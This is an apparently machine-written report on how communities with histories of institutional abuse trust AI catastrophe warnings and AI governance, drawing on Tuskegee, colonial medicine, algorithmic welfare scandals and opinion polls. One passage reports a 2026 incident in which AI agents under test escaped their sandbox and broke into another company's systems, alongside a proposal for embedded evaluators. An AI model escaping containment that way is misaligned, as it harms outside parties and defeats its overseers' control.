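# Public trust and legitimacy in AI risk governance among communities with histories of institutional abuse

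## What trust and legitimacy mean when the risk is an AI catastrophe

AI risk governance uses laws, company commitments, technical standards and inspections to limit the harm that artificial intelligence can do. Part of it deals with AI catastrophe, meaning mass death or an irreversible loss of human control caused by AI systems or people using them. Researchers and the heads of leading AI companies now warn the public that such a catastrophe is possible, and some say it could happen within a few years. Hardly anyone who hears the warning can check it, because that takes access to the systems and the training to study them. Everyone else must decide whether to rely on the people who have both.

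That decision is harder for a group that has relied on such people before and suffered for it. For forty years, US government doctors left Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis while telling them they were receiving care. Governments on several continents took land and children from Indigenous peoples. Whether groups with such histories believe a warning about AI and accept the rules that follow from it depends on trust, trustworthiness, distrust and legitimacy, which people tend not to distinguish in everyday speech.

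### The warnings from 2023 to 2026

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the best-known early warning, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of three leading companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Elon Musk and others had called for a pause in AI development two months earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023). The article's headline also raised the possibility that the new statement was a marketing ploy.

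In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that nobody could be sure its institutions were mature enough to wield it. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote, in posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two days later, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that the Pentagon rejected the warning. Later that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to make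 their models more capable at a slower pace. Altman and Musk backed him, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*.

### Trust, trustworthiness and distrust

Philosophers disagree substantially about what trust is, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. A workable definition for public affairs is the willingness to rely on someone who could harm you, while expecting that they will not. Reliance alone is not trust, since villagers may use the only clinic within reach while expecting to be treated badly there.

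Trust also depends on what someone is being trusted to do. *The Topology of Communities of Trust* gives the example of lending car keys, where the lender relies on the borrower's skill, goodwill and good sense in driving the car. The lender might not trust the same friend to look after a child. Faced with a warning about AI catastrophe, the public must rely on researchers for an account of what AI models can do, on companies for the results of their own tests, and on regulators for restraint in using any new powers. Someone can believe Hinton's warnings and still oppose new powers for the police. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) treats trust in AI systems, technology companies, regulators and scientists as separate and not interchangeable.

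According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the idea of trusting a ministry or a company is modelled on trust between people, and most philosophers would accept it only so far as the two share important features. An institution can be competent in much the same way a person can, but its goodwill is less like a person's because it has no feelings towards anyone. An institution's goodwill has to mean rules and habits that lead its staff to consider a group's interests even when nobody is watching.

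An institution is trustworthy if it is competent, honest and committed enough to deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill puts trustworthiness first and describes trust as a response to it. On her account, a campaign to "rebuild trust" has the order wrong, because only other people can give trust. In the British Academy's *Trust Trustworthiness Transparency*, she names honesty, competence and reliability as the qualities to judge. Other philosophers put more weight on goodwill, which matters to a group that institutions have abused, because an official can be truthful and reliable in carrying out a policy that harms the group.

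Trust can rest on competence, honesty and goodwill, and a company can give evidence of one without the others, as Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing in October 2026 shows. The company told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. That was candid, although Jay Ritter, a specialist in such listings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a long list of risks. The company was modest about its competence. It regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and it could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The filing gives outsiders the least help in judging goodwill. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words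 on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the company had said little about the risks to everyone else, though a prospectus exists to inform investors and this one does mention humanity. Still, a reader could accept the whole filing as honest and not know whose interests would prevail if safety and revenue conflicted.

Distrust is the expectation that an institution will fail or harm you. The philosopher Karen Jones, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, calls trust and distrust "contraries but not contradictories", with a neutral space between them. A person who has never heard of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, neither trusts nor distrusts it, and a clear account of its work might be enough to persuade them to trust it. Someone who expects harm from whoever sends the account will read it with that expectation in mind.

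Drawing on critical work in AI ethics, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) argue in *Beyond Abstract Compliance* that people who have lived with surveillance, discrimination and exclusion may rationally distrust AI systems, whatever ethical standards the systems meet, and that such mistrust is a legitimate response to injustice. They object to treating trust as something an engineer can build into a product and an auditor can certify. They see it as a relationship that communities and developers sustain over time, an idea they take partly from Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy in which a person becomes a person through others. Their argument is moral and does not establish how often distrust is well founded, but it is enough to reject the assumption that more trust is always better. O'Neill reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in REF's *O'Neill 1*, where she says people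 need to be able "to place and refuse trust intelligently", on evidence about the matter in hand.

### Perceived and normative legitimacy

Trust concerns what an institution will do, while legitimacy concerns its right to decide. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that an authority has the right to make a decision and that they should obey it. Normative legitimacy is whether the authority has that right by some stated moral or democratic standard. Propaganda can convince people that a government has this right when it doesn't. A community can also deny the right of a properly elected government that does have it, perhaps because earlier elected governments stole from that community through legislation. Surveys can measure only perceived legitimacy, so anyone judging normative legitimacy has to argue from a stated standard.

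Trust and legitimacy can also exist without each other. A defendant may accept that a court has the right to try her but expect it to get the verdict wrong, and a patient may trust a doctor who has no authority to give him orders.

Political scientists usually trace legitimacy to three sources: having a say (input), fair procedure (throughput) and good results (output). People have a say when those affected by a decision take part in it, directly or through representatives they can remove. A procedure is fair when the decision-makers follow known rules, give reasons, keep their own interests out of it and allow an appeal. Results are good when a rule prevents the harm it targets without causing new harm to somebody else.

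These tests can be applied to a proposal in Amodei's essay. He wants each leading AI company to give outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He cites bank supervision, where officials sometimes work inside the bank, as a precedent. Anthropic has committed to the arrangement, and Altman has said that OpenAI will do the same.

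The proposal does best on results. Evaluators who watch training as it happens could catch dangerous behaviour that a test of the finished model would miss, though nobody yet knows how often they would. But the proposal addresses only one kind of harm. An evaluator looking for signs that a model is escaping control will not necessarily notice that a police force is using the same model to pick out the wrong suspects. How well the proposal does on procedure depends on who chooses and pays the evaluators, whether the company can send them away, and how much they may publish.

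The proposal fails to give the public a say, at least in its present form. Anthropic made the commitment "unilaterally", in Amodei's word. He does write that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that slower development would leave more time for public deliberation. He also asks governments to impose the requirement on other companies. If a parliament did so after open hearings, the rule would have a far better claim to have come from the public, even with its wording unchanged. But a small minority that parliaments have outvoted for generations might still not think it had been heard.

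### Which communities, and why they are not one bloc

In this field, an affected community is a group that would bear the effects of an AI system, disaster or rule. This report is most concerned with groups that institutions have abused, including Black Americans, Indigenous peoples, formerly colonised populations, people living under heavy policing, and Marshall Islanders, whose atolls the United States used for nuclear tests. These groups have little else in common. Different institutions harmed them in different ways, and some of those institutions have since apologised or paid compensation while others have done neither.

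Members of the same community can also disagree. Amugongo and colleagues define a community by its social ties, which may come from a shared place, from religious or ethnic identity, or from practices of solidarity, and this definition doesn't require members to agree. An elder who remembers a forced removal, her grandson who writes software and the council that represents them both may hold three different views of the same AI company. Research on the general public offers some indirect evidence of such disagreement. Flanders and Nungsari sorted 40,960 people from 24 countries into eleven groups by their values, and found that most disagreement over whether AI is good for humanity was within the groups. Their preprint has not passed peer review, and they did not study abused communities or ask about catastrophe. Still, if people with similar values disagree this much about AI, a shared history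 is a weak basis for guessing what any one person thinks. General claims about "marginalised communities" usually obscure which people were asked.

### Why catastrophe makes trust harder

The public can judge ordinary regulators by their record. If food inspectors miss contaminated meat, the mistake soon becomes known, and after some years people can tell how well the inspectors do their job. Trust in AI often draws on similar experience. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and observed that trust in a diagnostic tool may derive partly from trust in the health system that uses it. They were also somewhat surprised that the empirical studies almost never covered artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Most of what researchers know about trust in AI therefore concerns products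 whose performance people can observe.

An AI catastrophe has no such record, and quiet years do little to supply one. Suppose a listener gives equal odds to two views: that there is no danger at all, and that there is a 5 percent chance of catastrophe every year. One uneventful year should raise her confidence in "no danger" from 50 percent to about 51, and ten should raise it only to about 63. The people who issue the warnings also expect the danger to grow as models improve, which makes past calm weaker evidence about next year. A regulator has the same trouble interpreting calm. If nothing happens after a rule comes into force, the rule may have worked, the danger may never have existed, or everyone may have been lucky.

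Near misses fill some of the gap, but experts interpret them differently. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its enclosed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over the entire internet. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. An outsider who wants to defer to the best-qualified expert will find Turing Award winners on both sides. She may also get an incorrect account of the event. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The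 Race They Started*, for example, described the attack as the misbehaviour of an agent in a joint project between the two companies.

Much of the evidence is held inside the companies. Samuel Jay, who directs AI strategy at a university in Denver, told the television station Denver7 that people should give some weight to what those working on the technology say, because they see the alarming moments before anyone else does. That is a sound reason to credit them with knowledge, but not with honesty or goodwill, and engineers close enough to have that knowledge are usually paid by the company and often own shares in it. O'Neill argues in her BBC essay *A Point of View* that the untrustworthy have to pretend to be trustworthy, so they will withhold the evidence, tamper with it or bury it in publicity. Outsiders may be unable for a long time to tell a company with nothing to report from one that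 is hiding something. Embedded evaluators would help, but the public would then have to trust the evaluators. In October 2026, some 400 scientists went further and proposed an international registry of serious security incidents that should eventually be open to the public.

People ordinarily extend trust in small amounts and withdraw it after a betrayal. If they are harmed, they can also start a procedure to seek correction, compensation or sanction. None of this works after mass death or a permanent loss of control. When the Denver7 interviewer asked whether the world would need a disaster before it took the danger seriously, Jay answered "Probably", and hoped that it would not kill thousands or millions of people. Unlimited belief is also risky, because emergency powers and surveillance can outlast the danger that justified them. A community that has lived under such measures has reason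 to count them as a harm in their own right.

Institutions have no record on AI catastrophe, so people have to judge them by their record on other things. How much that record should count depends on what went wrong before. D'Cruz (2020), in a philosophical handbook on trust, suggests that distrust based on doubts about competence may be limited to one field of expertise. For example, a health agency's past misjudgment of an epidemic is weak evidence of how it would handle AI. But if the agency lied to its patients, that reflects on its honesty, and those patients have no obvious reason to think it would lie only about medicine.

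## How abuse by institutions produces lasting distrust

Abuse destroys trust only once people find out about it. The men in the Tuskegee syphilis study kept seeing the doctors who were deceiving them, some for decades. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed about 600 poor Black men in Alabama, roughly two thirds of whom had syphilis, and gave them hot meals, sham treatment and money towards their burial. Penicillin became the standard treatment in the mid-1940s, but the doctors withheld it and discouraged the men from consulting anyone else. *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* (Alsan and Wanamaker, 2016) quotes a letter that presented a painful spinal tap as the men's "last chance to get a second examination".

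The public learned of the Tuskegee syphilis study in 1972 from Jean Heller, a reporter at the Associated Press, when most of the victims were already dead. Such disclosures reveal concealment as well as harm, and the concealment may damage trust more because it shows that officials were willing to lie as long as they weren't caught. The Havasupai people of Arizona similarly learned that researchers had used their blood samples in studies they had not agreed to.

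How far news of abuse changes people's opinions depends partly on whether they think it concerns people like them. In Alsan and Wanamaker's model, everyone starts with the same opinion of doctors. People who dealt with doctors as young adults, such as women who gave birth in hospital and men who served in the armed forces, have some good experience to weigh against the news. People who resemble the victims in race, sex, age and home region take the news as evidence of how doctors would treat them. Distrust should therefore be greatest among those who resemble the victims and have little experience with doctors. Alsan and Wanamaker find a parallel in opinion polls from before and after Los Angeles police officers beat Rodney King, a Black motorist, in 1991. The share of people who said police in most cities did not treat Black and white people equally fairly rose by 18 percent among Black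 men and 7 percent among Black women, and fell among whites.

Families and neighbours then pass the story on to people born later. French colonial governments ran forced medical campaigns against sleeping sickness in Central Africa until the 1950s. Lowes and Montero (2021), in *The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa*, cite anthropologists who heard rumours in the Central African Republic about thirty years later that the injections had caused deaths. In Cameroon, memories of the campaigns contributed to resistance to a tetanus vaccine in 1990. The Eton people there have a song about the pain of the injections and the policemen who hit anyone too weak to fetch water afterwards.

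Whether distrust spreads from the offending institution to others is less certain. People who doubt an institution's honesty or goodwill can come to distrust everything it does, but that is still distrust of one institution. For distrust to spread from a health service to the police, or from a government to a technology company, people must also believe that both institutions have the same motives or the same low opinion of their group.

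New mistreatment can sustain distrust passed down from earlier generations. A patient whose doctor dismisses her pain has her own reason to believe her grandmother's warnings about doctors, whereas twenty years of good care might have led her to doubt them.

These steps are plausible, but a community that distrusts an institution often has other reasons to avoid it, such as poverty, distance or bad service. To isolate the effect of one abuse, researchers need a comparison group that resembles the community in other respects but was less exposed to it.

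### The CIA's vaccination ruse in Pakistan

In March 2011 a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, began offering hepatitis B vaccine to children in a poor part of Abbottabad. He was working for the CIA, which suspected that Osama bin Laden was hiding in the city and wanted DNA from the children in his compound. The health workers Afridi hired did not know this. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and in July The Guardian exposed the ruse. The Pakistani Taliban then accused vaccination workers of spying and claimed that the polio vaccine was a plot to sterilise Muslims.

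Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, estimated the effect of the disclosure on vaccination rates using a method called difference-in-differences. They compared the change in vaccination rates in districts where the Taliban had many sympathisers with the change in districts where it had few. Comparing changes accounts for the fact that some districts had always vaccinated fewer children, and for other causes, such as a vaccine shortage, that affected both groups equally. Suppose, to take invented figures, that vaccination rose from 70 to 72 percent in districts with few sympathisers and fell from 60 to 50 percent in those with many. Without the disclosure, the rate in the second group would probably have risen by 2 points too, so the estimated effect is a drop of 12 points. The estimate is only right if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

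Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann compared children by month of birth, since those born later spent more of their early life after the disclosure. They ranked districts by their vote for an alliance of Islamist parties with close ties to the Taliban. Vaccination fell by 23 to 39 percent in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support, relative to those at the 10th percentile. They found no sign that vaccination trends in these districts had differed before the disclosure. Vaccination drives did not differ systematically between the two kinds of district, so the fall came mainly from parents who no longer wanted the vaccine. Parents also became less likely to take a sick child to a qualified doctor. Districts had 0.8 more polio cases for each additional standard deviation of Islamist support, an increase equal to the average number of cases per district.

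The study cannot fully separate the effect of the ruse from that of the Taliban's use of it. The effects came from districts where many people did not trust or follow mainstream media, and vaccination fell more for girls than for boys, which fits the rumour about sterilisation. In a later summary, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann conclude that groups with an interest in spreading mistrust can magnify the doubts an event creates. Their method leaves out any loss of trust that all districts shared, so the total effect may have been larger. The study covers only the first years after the disclosure and therefore cannot show how long the distrust lasted.

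### Colonial medicine in Central Africa

The evidence from Central Africa covers a much longer period. Between 1921 and 1956, mobile teams under French military doctors visited villages in Cameroon and in what are now Chad, Gabon, the Republic of Congo and the Central African Republic. They forced people, often at gunpoint, to undergo examinations that sometimes included spinal taps. They injected people with atoxyl, an arsenic compound that blinded up to 20 percent of patients, whether or not they were known to have sleeping sickness. The French kept using it well into the 1930s, about a decade after other colonial powers had stopped, because it was cheap and convenient. Later the teams gave whole villages Lomidine, which doctors considered too dangerous for Europeans. It sometimes caused gangrene or death, and it turned out not to prevent sleeping sickness.

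Lowes and Montero located these visits using thirty years of French military archives and compared the locations with recent health surveys. The average area was visited in 15 different years. That much exposure was associated with a drop of 5.8 percentage points in the share of nine standard vaccinations that young children had received, which averaged about half. It was also associated with a rise of 5.4 percentage points in refusals of a free finger-prick test for anaemia or HIV.

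The colonial teams might have chosen places where people were already wary, so Lowes and Montero used soil to predict where the teams went. Colonial officials associated sleeping sickness with cassava, partly because people soak the crop in water where tsetse flies live, and their teams went more often to places where the soil suited cassava better than millet. Soil should affect vaccination today only through the campaigns. When Lowes and Montero used only the variation in visits that soil predicted, the effects grew to 12.5 points for vaccination and 8.2 for refusals. They also examined land within 50 kilometres of the old border between French and British Cameroon. On the British side, which had no such campaigns, the soil predicted neither outcome.

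The direction of these findings is more certain than their size. Only 4.8 percent of people surveyed refused the blood test. If the average respondent lived in an area of average exposure, an effect of 5.4 points would imply a refusal rate slightly below zero in places the teams never visited, which is impossible. Refusal is also an indirect measure of distrust, since some people may fear the result, although refusals also rose for the anaemia test, whose result is less frightening. The vaccination figures do not account for differences in access to vaccines. However, in separate surveys in Cameroon and Gabon, people in heavily visited areas reported no more difficulty reaching a clinic but were more likely to have had no contact with the health system.

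In Cameroon, Lowes and Montero also compared people who lived in the same place but belonged to different ethnic groups. The exposure of a person's own group strongly predicted refusal, which suggests that parents passed the distrust on to their children. The exposure of neighbouring groups also predicted refusal, so people may have learned distrust from those around them too.

The distrust of medicine did not spread to other institutions. In surveys from Cameroon and Gabon, exposure to the campaigns had no effect on trust in neighbours, local government, the police or traditional leaders. World Bank health projects did worse in areas the campaigns had visited heavily, by about the difference between "moderately satisfactory" and "moderately unsatisfactory", but other World Bank projects did not. One possible reason is that injections remained in use after the colonial government left. It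 would be a mistake to assume that people whom doctors have abused will distrust an AI regulator for that reason. There is a stronger case for expecting distrust to spread when the same government that committed the abuse is asking for trust again.

### Tuskegee and the dispute over memory

Alsan and Wanamaker's study of Tuskegee is the most disputed of the three. They compared Black men aged 45 to 74 with white men and with Black women, before and after the 1972 disclosure, and also compared people by distance from Tuskegee. Black men diverged from the other groups after 1972, and more so the closer they lived to Tuskegee, as would be expected if the disclosure mattered. For each standard deviation closer to Tuskegee, older Black men had 1.29 fewer contacts a year with a doctor outside hospital relative to white men, and 0.97 fewer relative to Black women, a drop of 20 to 30 percent. Their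 death rate rose by about 3.5 percent relative to white men and 7 percent relative to Black women. Alsan and Wanamaker calculated that the disclosure reduced Black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.4 years, about 35 percent of the gap between Black and white men in 1980. In the published version (2017), they put the loss at up to 1.5 years.

The timing suggests that the Tuskegee disclosure had an effect, because Black Americans' access to medical care had been improving. Southern hospitals desegregated in 1966, when President Johnson made it a condition of federal funding, and the death rates of older Black and white men were converging until the early 1970s. The evidence about trust itself is weaker, coming from a 1998 survey in which Black men who lived closer to Tuskegee distrusted doctors more. A single survey taken 26 years after the disclosure cannot show that trust fell because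 of it.

The paediatrician Aaron Carroll raised three objections in The New York Times' *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?* (2016). He found it hard to believe that Black men had not shared their fears with Black women, whose behaviour changed much less. He noted that a circle around Tuskegee covers most of the Deep South, where many other things could have worsened Black men's health. And he thought clinics might have been turning Black men away, in which case fewer visits would not show distrust. Alsan and Wanamaker had anticipated the objection about geography. Their results held within the South alone, and when they centred the circle on other places, the effect was smaller for 92 to 98 percent of those places. Kaestner (2024), in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, examined the data and concluded that the theory lacked support, that the methods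 were faulty, and that there was no credible evidence that Black men's deaths had increased. He accepts that the experiment could plausibly have created mistrust, so his criticism mostly weakens the claim about mortality.

More recently, a University of Georgia study described in *Study underlines role of past injustices in medical mistrust* (Baggett, 2024) found that Black residents near Tuskegee were much slower than their white neighbours to get Covid-19 vaccines. The gap could reflect memories of the syphilis study exposed there fifty years earlier, or worse treatment of Black residents in the area since then.

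If memory of the Tuskegee study drives distrust, people who know about it should trust doctors less, but surveys have generally not found this. In Baltimore, Brandon, Isaac and LaVeist (2005) found that Black respondents trusted medical care less than white respondents did, but were no more likely to know about Tuskegee. Knowing about it did not predict distrust in either group. Alsan and Wanamaker give the survey little weight because of criticism of its methods. The larger Tuskegee Legacy Project tested the common belief that Black Americans avoid medical research because of Tuskegee. Its questionnaire, Claudio (2007) explains in *Environmental Justice*, measured willingness to take part separately from fear of being a "guinea pig". Black respondents were more fearful than white ones but just as willing. However, respondents were only saying what they would do, and some might decide differently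 when a recruiter called.

Asking people what they know about the Tuskegee study may also be a poor way to detect memory of it. Some people will not recall the study unprompted but will recognise its name. *Identifying the Tuskegee Syphilis Study* examines this difference between recall and recognition. A man might also have learned from his father to stay away from the county hospital without ever hearing why.

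Two historians who spoke to Carroll thought it was misguided to look for memories of the Tuskegee study. Susan Reverby, an authority on the study, said that people often use "Tuskegee" as a metaphor for structural racism. Alice Dreger said that African Americans who distrust the health system see plenty of reasons around them and "don't have to look back 40 years". An experiment by Alsan, Garrick and Graziani (2019), which Lowes and Montero cite, also shows that present conditions matter. The researchers randomly assigned Black men with the same history to a Black or a white doctor, and those assigned a Black doctor were more likely to accept a flu vaccine and blood tests.

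Among Black Americans, the evidence that current treatment contributes to distrust is stronger than the evidence that knowledge of the Tuskegee study does. The case that memory of past abuse contributes is stronger in Central Africa, where the old colonial border and reports of equal access to clinics make current conditions a less likely explanation. An institution that blames all distrust on the past may overlook how its own staff behave now, and apologizing for past abuse will not help patients whom doctors still ignore.

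### Harm from automated systems

Governments already use automated systems to decide whom to investigate, bill or arrest, and their mistakes have given some communities new reasons for distrust. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud between about 2005 and 2019. From 2013 it used a model that gave each application a risk score, and officials checked the applications with the highest scores. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The officials did not learn why an application had scored highly. The law at the time allowed the authority to reclaim a whole year's benefit over a small error, such as a missing signature, and some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Parents with low incomes or an immigrant background suffered most.

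The model was only part of the problem, since human investigators also pursued all the clients of particular childminding agencies on suspicion. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of several hundred families, but a parliamentary committee did not report on the whole affair until December 2020. The government resigned the next month. Trust in parliament fell in Dutch surveys over the following years. The scandal's share of that fall is unknown because the pandemic and a very long attempt to form a government came in the same period. National samples also reveal little about the affected families.

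Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple division to estimate welfare recipients' fortnightly incomes. It spread each person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported to the benefits agency, Centrelink. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, the scheme counted A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden income while she was out of work. She then had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before. The scheme did the most harm to people with irregular work, and it raised about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

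Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was probably unlawful without new legislation. From 2017, members of a review tribunal rejected debts calculated this way, but the scheme continued until the government conceded a court case in November 2019. A royal commission reported in 2023. Much of the evidence about trust afterwards comes from testimony, including from people who had become afraid to deal with Centrelink at all. The testimony shows how severe the effect could be but not how common it was.

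In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, outside his home in front of his wife and young daughters for a theft of watches that he had not committed. Facial recognition software had matched a blurred image from a shop's security camera to his old driving licence photograph. Detectives then showed a set of photographs to a security contractor who had watched the footage but not seen the theft, and she picked out Williams. He spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors dropped the case within about two weeks. False matches also led Detroit police to arrest Michael Oliver, another Black man, in 2019 and Porcha Woodruff, a Black woman who was eight months pregnant, in 2023. The city did not agree until June 2024 to stop making arrests based only on a match, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one.

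No well-known study has measured how these arrests affected trust among Black residents of Detroit. Many had reasons to distrust the police before the software arrived, so a survey taken only afterwards could not isolate its effect. The same problem applies to the Dutch and Australian cases. Researchers would need a comparison like the Pakistani one, between people of similar background but different exposure, whose trust was measured before the scandal broke. The cases do show that officials can keep defending an automated system for years while the people it harms are telling them it is wrong.

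### When distrust is reasonable

Knowles, Fledderjohann and colleagues, of Lancaster University and IBM, argue in *Trustworthy AI and the Logics of Intersectional Resistance* (2023) that marginalised people have good reason to distrust AI when it adds to their marginalisation. Their conclusion is close to that of Amugongo and colleagues, but their reason is that trusting makes people vulnerable, and this vulnerability is more dangerous for some than for others. A person with money and security can try a new system to find out whether it deserves trust. Someone without them may reasonably judge the risk too high or ask for more evidence first. On this view, two people who know the same facts about a system can both be right even if only one of them trusts it.

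Suppose a person has a chance *p* of being treated properly by a system, gains *G* if she is and loses *L* if she is not. Relying on the system is worthwhile when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *L*/(*L* + *G*). If she would lose about as much as she would gain, *p* must be above about 50 percent. If she could lose her flat over a false accusation, and that loss is nine times the gain, *p* must be above 90 percent. Two applicants who agree that a benefits system works properly 80 percent of the time should therefore make different choices about it if only one of them risks losing her flat.

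Knowles and colleagues argue that people can justifiably distrust AI if the institutions that use it have treated them callously, even if AI itself has never harmed them. They cite SyRI, a Dutch system separate from the childcare model, which searched government databases for possible benefit fraud and singled out deprived neighbourhoods. They also doubt that AI regulation will reassure people who have known the law mainly as a source of inequality. They are arguing that such distrust can be justified, and they acknowledge that this does not show how many people feel it.

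Justified distrust can still lead people to reject something true and useful, and the harms tend to fall on those with the best reasons for distrust. Pakistani parents had good evidence that a vaccination team had been a cover for spies, but the vaccines still worked, and children caught polio without them. If Alsan and Wanamaker are right about mortality, some Black men died early because they avoided doctors who could have helped them.

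Knowles and colleagues can answer that the institution is at fault and has a duty to make trust worth the risk for those who are worst off. That seems right as a judgement of blame, but blaming the institution does not help a child with polio. As the calculation above shows, their argument can justify a decision not to rely on an institution, but it does not make what the institution says false. The two applicants agreed on the facts and still made different choices.

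Suppose a listener thinks that AI companies would issue the same warnings whether or not the danger was real, because warnings attract publicity and investment. Then the warnings should not change her beliefs about the danger. They would be evidence that AI is safe only if she thought companies were more likely to give a warning when there was no danger than when there was. She needs a source with different motives. A mother in Abbottabad could ask a doctor whom her family had known for years whether the polio vaccine was safe. Few people could be that kind of source on an unreleased AI model.

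## What surveys show about AI risk and trust in regulators

Surveys can measure whom people would believe about AI and how much they trust the governments that might regulate it. But few surveys include enough members of an abused community to describe it well, and the answers depend heavily on the question asked.

The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, questioned 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026. It asked whether they expected AI's impact over the next 20 years to be positive or negative, for society and for themselves. *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers by group. The table shows these answers as percentages and omits people who answered "equally both".

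| Group | Society: negative | Society: positive | Society: not sure | Personally: negative | Personally: positive | Personally: not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 43 | 15 | 12 | 33 | 21 | 18 |
| Hispanic | 36 | 18 | 18 | 26 | 23 | 24 |
| Black | 35 | 15 | 18 | 26 | 20 | 27 |
| Asian | 24 | 30 | 8 | 20 | 41 | 10 |

White and Black adults were equally likely to expect AI to be good for society. Black adults were 8 points less likely to expect it to be bad, but more were unsure. Among people who gave a view, the gap was 6 points, with 49 percent of white adults and 43 percent of Black adults expecting a bad effect. When Pew asked about the effect on them personally, "not sure" was the most common answer among Black adults, though only by a point.

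Some people who are unsure may be waiting for better information, and others may doubt that anyone can see 20 years ahead, so being unsure does not necessarily mean distrusting anyone. Unfamiliarity probably explains little of the difference, since 49 percent of Black adults and 46 percent of white adults use chatbots, and similar shares have heard a lot about them. More than half of Black adults and about six in ten or more of each other group thought AI was advancing too quickly.

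According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 67 percent of adults had little or no confidence in the US government "to regulate use of AI effectively", up from 62 percent in 2024. That share rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats and fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans, making Democrats the less confident party. In both years, 59 percent of adults had little or no confidence in US companies "to develop and use AI responsibly".

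The presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican in the meantime, so many people were probably judging the administration in office. This complicates comparisons by race. Black Americans mostly vote Democratic, so if a 2026 poll found that they had less confidence in the government than white Americans did, party loyalty could explain much of the gap. A pollster would need to compare Black and white Democrats, preferably under presidents of both parties, before attributing the gap to older causes such as a history of institutional abuse.

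### Fear of catastrophe and support for a pause

YouGov polled 1,500 Latino registered voters online for the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA) between 24 September and 6 October 2026, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. *What Latino Voters Can Teach Washington About AI Governance* (Braga, 2026) reports that 60 percent feared AI could cause human extinction or a global catastrophe in the next few decades. Larger shares worried about AI taking ordinary people's jobs (74 percent) and about their personal data (72 percent). Sixty-one percent favoured pausing the development of more advanced AI until appropriate safety standards were in place.

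The 60 percent includes people with very different beliefs. Someone who gives extinction a 2 percent chance may fear it as much as someone who thinks it likely, and some respondents could have taken "global catastrophe" to mean a war or an economic collapse. The interviews also began about two weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, so fear may have been higher than usual.

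The people who feared catastrophe were also not necessarily the ones who wanted a pause. The two groups made up 60 and 61 percent of the sample, so as few as 21 percent of respondents could have held both views. A voter might support a pause to protect her job, without thinking about extinction.

The institute then asked whom people trusted to keep them safe as AI develops. Technology chief executives had the lowest share, at 19 percent, compared with 22 percent for AI companies, 27 percent for Congress and 28 percent for the president. Half trusted scientists, the only group that more people trusted than distrusted. People are therefore more likely to listen to a warning from scientists than one from a chief executive, but many of the scientists who know the most about advanced AI work for AI companies, and the question did not distinguish them from university scientists.

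Other polls from the same period appear to offer a national comparison. An October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, found that 64 percent of US adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure AI stays under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

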